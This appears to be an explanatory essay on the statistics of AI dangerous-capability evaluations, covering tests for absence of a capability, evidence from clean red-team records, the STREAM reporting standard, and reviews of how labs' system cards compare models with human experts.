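In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided test for absence. The evaluator first sets the lowest success rate that would matter for safety, and assumes that the model's true rate is at least that high. The test supports absence only if the observed number of successes, or fewer, would be improbable under that assumption. The next table shows what this requires when the success rate is set at 5% and the risk of wrongly declaring the capability absent is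 also 5%.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

A plan with 59 attempts is the cheapest, but a model well below the limit would fail it almost half the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Such a test compares the 5% limit with a clearly safer rate, such as 1%. After each attempt, the evaluator calculates how many times more probable the results so far are at 1% than at 5%. Every failure by the model multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and every success by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

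If the evaluator declares the capability absent when the ratio reaches 20, the risk of a false declaration is at most 5%. This follows from Ville's theorem, which also limits false findings of a difference when an evaluator checks a Bayes factor repeatedly. The evaluator gives up if the ratio falls to a second, lower threshold. A model that never succeeds would pass after 73 attempts, and each success would add 40 more. A model with a true success rate of 1% would pass after 73 attempts, instead of the 124 in the table, about 48% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

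If a company tests ten capabilities at a 5% risk of error each, and all ten are exactly at the limit, it has about a 40% chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk among the ten tests, which raises the number of clean attempts each one needs from 59 to 104. The company doesn't need the correction if it claims only that all ten capabilities are absent, and makes that claim only when every test passes. As with TOST, a single failed test then blocks the claim.

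When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited reports that models lacked certain capabilities had too little statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them. This doesn't show that the models had those capabilities.

### How much a clean record should change someone's mind

The upper bound is valid for any number of attempts, but it may add little to what a safety team already believes. Kaur therefore asks how far a test with no harmful answers should shift the odds from a worrying rate of such answers towards a rate half as high. With 520 prompts, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 if the worrying rate is 1%, but only 1.3 if it is 0.1%.

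Kaur gives the number of prompts that various conclusions require, assuming that every answer is harmless and the prompts are independent.

| What the clean record has to do | Worrying rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be less than 5% likely at the worrying rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

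A team that starts at even odds and considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a delay needs evidence that shifts those odds a hundredfold. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for a failure rate of 1% but far too few for 0.1%. Public benchmarks can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

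Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence with fewer attempts. Suppose they obtain dangerous help in 90% of campaigns against a model known to have a capability, and wrongly report success in 10% of campaigns against a model without it. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model lacks the capability. If the odds were even beforehand, one failure lowers the probability of danger to 10%, the threshold for precautions in the first example.

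The result depends on both rates. If the testers also reported success in 85% of campaigns against the harmless model, five failed campaigns would shift the odds less than a single failed campaign did before. Kaur adds that a campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the last. Laboratories often have a model known to have the capability, but Kaur says they almost never report how often their testers succeed with it.

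UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers arguments from inability good enough for systems with low capabilities, but says confidence in them should fall as evaluation results approach the threshold for concern. In the invented example, a model that scores 20 is almost certainly well below the experts. One that scores 36 only just passes the test, and slightly better prompting could change the result.

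### What STREAM asks companies to report

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities. A model report can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all. These are the criteria that matter most for a comparison with experts:

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure for the model's score | The number of runs |
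| Expert sample | The number of people and their qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them |
| Human scores | Summary statistics | Their uncertainty, and any differences from the model's test |
| Meaning of a score | Whether it is strong evidence for or against the capability | The score ranges that would count, and whether the evaluators set them in advance |
| Overall conclusion | What evidence would have changed it | Whether the evaluators registered this beforehand |

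STREAM covers the quality of reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can still satisfy it. It also lets evaluators choose the measure of uncertainty and does not specify a test for comparing the model with the experts.

The sample texts in STREAM show how separate confidence intervals can mislead a reader who compares a model with experts. In one, an invented model scores 47.3%, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. In another, experts score 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If both scores came from the same benchmark, a test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.01, but a reader might conclude that the scores do not differ because the intervals overlap slightly.

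The 90% interval for the gap would run from about −24 to −5 points. With a 10-point margin, the data would not show whether the model is meaningfully worse than the experts. The interval is probably also too narrow, because the range around the model's score, like SecureBio's ± 0.3, seems to cover only the variation between runs.

Another sample text lists results that would raise a model's risk level, including a score above the expert average on at least two benchmarks. This rule doesn't account for chance. If there were only two benchmarks, a model exactly as good as the experts would beat their average on both only about a quarter of the time. A safety team would do better to raise the risk level once it is likely enough that the model is no more than a set margin below the experts.

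### What three reports from 2025 disclosed

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most.

Across all the reports, 16 of the 23 criteria in their summary were met at least partly, eight of them fully. No report met the other seven. Individual evaluations did much worse. The best-documented evaluation in the o3 report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented one in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23. No evaluation in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

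Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. None of their three reports gave both the experts' scores and confidence intervals for the model's score, which a reader would need to test whether the model matched the experts. Google DeepMind left out the experts' scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic left out the confidence intervals.

Reed and colleagues compared Gemini's results on six tests with published expert scores. Gemini scored higher on three, and they judged it "plausibly within the margin of error" on the other three. That describes the uncertainty fairly but does not establish that Gemini matched the experts on those three. The virology comparison is also uneven, because the experts had to find every correct option and Gemini had to find only one.

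The question format can change how two models compare. In OpenAI's results, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the version with one correct option. When SecureBio later gave them the harder version, which it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. With enough data, the two models could have passed an equivalence test on the first version despite differing by 9 points on the second.

None of the reports stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not explain how they would combine into a higher or lower risk level. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh evidence as a whole, and ask only for an example set of results that would indicate a higher risk than expected.

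Three reports are a small sample, and all three reviewers had helped write the standard they were applying, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents is consistent with their findings. The documents gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials for only one result.

Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can elicit a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

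### Comparisons with people in newer reports

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3 because it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Beating that baseline on most levels is closer to a claim that the model is better than people. A claim of parity would need a margin, such as how many extra actions the model could take and still count as equal.

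Safety decisions use other evidence. In the Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) calls the model its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. This kind of decision calls for a one-sided test.

Google DeepMind used experts differently for the older Gemini 3 Pro, working with specialists to estimate the costs of several high-impact cyberattacks and studying how far the model could reduce those costs. This measures potential harm more directly than comparing test scores does, because a model could make an attack much cheaper without matching experts, or match them at a task that accounts for little of the cost.

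In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons (CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). It bases this conclusion partly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model.

None of these statements is itself an equivalence test or a Bayes factor. Anthropic's comes closest in form, since "differed only modestly" is a claim that a gap is negligible.

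Comparisons with earlier models also carry a risk that McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting". If each new model can be up to 5 points better than the last and still count as similar, four releases could add 20 points even though each counted as similar to the one before. Comparing every model with a fixed expert baseline would prevent this.

### The decision about Claude Mythos 5.1

The conclusion about Opus 5.5 therefore depends on whether Anthropic was right about Mythos 5.1. On the CB-2 question, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon. The same conclusion covers Fable 5.1, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026).

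Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence in September 2026 agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but they were uneasy about how much depended on the judgement of a few specialists. The group may have had fewer than ten members, and only three gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. Even if all three had found the model inadequate, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar experts who would disagree would be 63%. If ten experts had all found it inadequate, the bound would be 26%.

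Anthropic says that the weaknesses Opus 5.5 shares with Mythos 5.1 "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise". A few experts can be enough to support such a claim if the model makes mistakes that any specialist would recognise as fatal to the project. But the claim then depends on how consistently the model makes those mistakes, and on whether better prompting or a competent human partner could correct them.

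The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in one automated test of modelling and designing RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens of text, which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the resources. They propose that Anthropic raise the limit and show how the score changes. This remedy doesn't depend on comparing a person's time with a model's in money, which is a rough method.

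They were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to examine for other risks. An independent assessor could have seen the unpublished data and judged how strong the experts' evidence was.

The reviewers and Anthropic agree that CB-2 ability is unlikely, but "unlikely" could mean a probability of 2% or 20%. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as taking unneeded precautions, 2% would be low enough to forgo extra precautions and 20% would not. Anthropic already applies expanded biological safeguards to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the decision was not between full safeguards and none. A stated probability would still help readers judge whether those safeguards are sufficient.

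Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that the company said Fable 5.2's biology safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. This is a non-inferiority claim, so it too needs a margin. If testers had failed to get past the safeguards in 100 independent attempts on each model, the true success rate for each could still be as high as 3%.

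### How to report the invented dataset

The following paragraph reports the invented comparison in a form a safety team could use. It is based on the version in which the five experts got 7, 9, 12, 14 and 16 of their 20 questions right, and it allows for the differences between them. The reason given for the margin is also invented.

> The model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly. Five specialists each answered 20 of another 100 questions from the same pool and scored 58% overall, with individual scores from 35% to 80%. The model's estimated lead is 4 points, with a 95% interval from 14 points behind to 22 points ahead. Before the test, the evaluators set a margin of 10 points, because biosecurity advisers judged that a model within 10 points of specialists would give an attacker nearly as much help as specialists could. With a flat prior on each accuracy, the probability that the model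 is no more than 10 points below specialists is 94%. The probability that the two are within 10 points of each other is 67%, mainly because the model may be further ahead. The 94% figure would rise to 98% if all specialists were equally able, and fall to 84% with a margin of 5 points. The threshold for precautions is 10%, and the probability would fall below it only for someone who had put it below about 1% before the test. Five people are too few to show reliably how much specialists differ. The model ran only once, the two sides answered different questions, and a written test may not predict practical help in a laboratory. The evaluators recommend the safeguards for an expert-level model.
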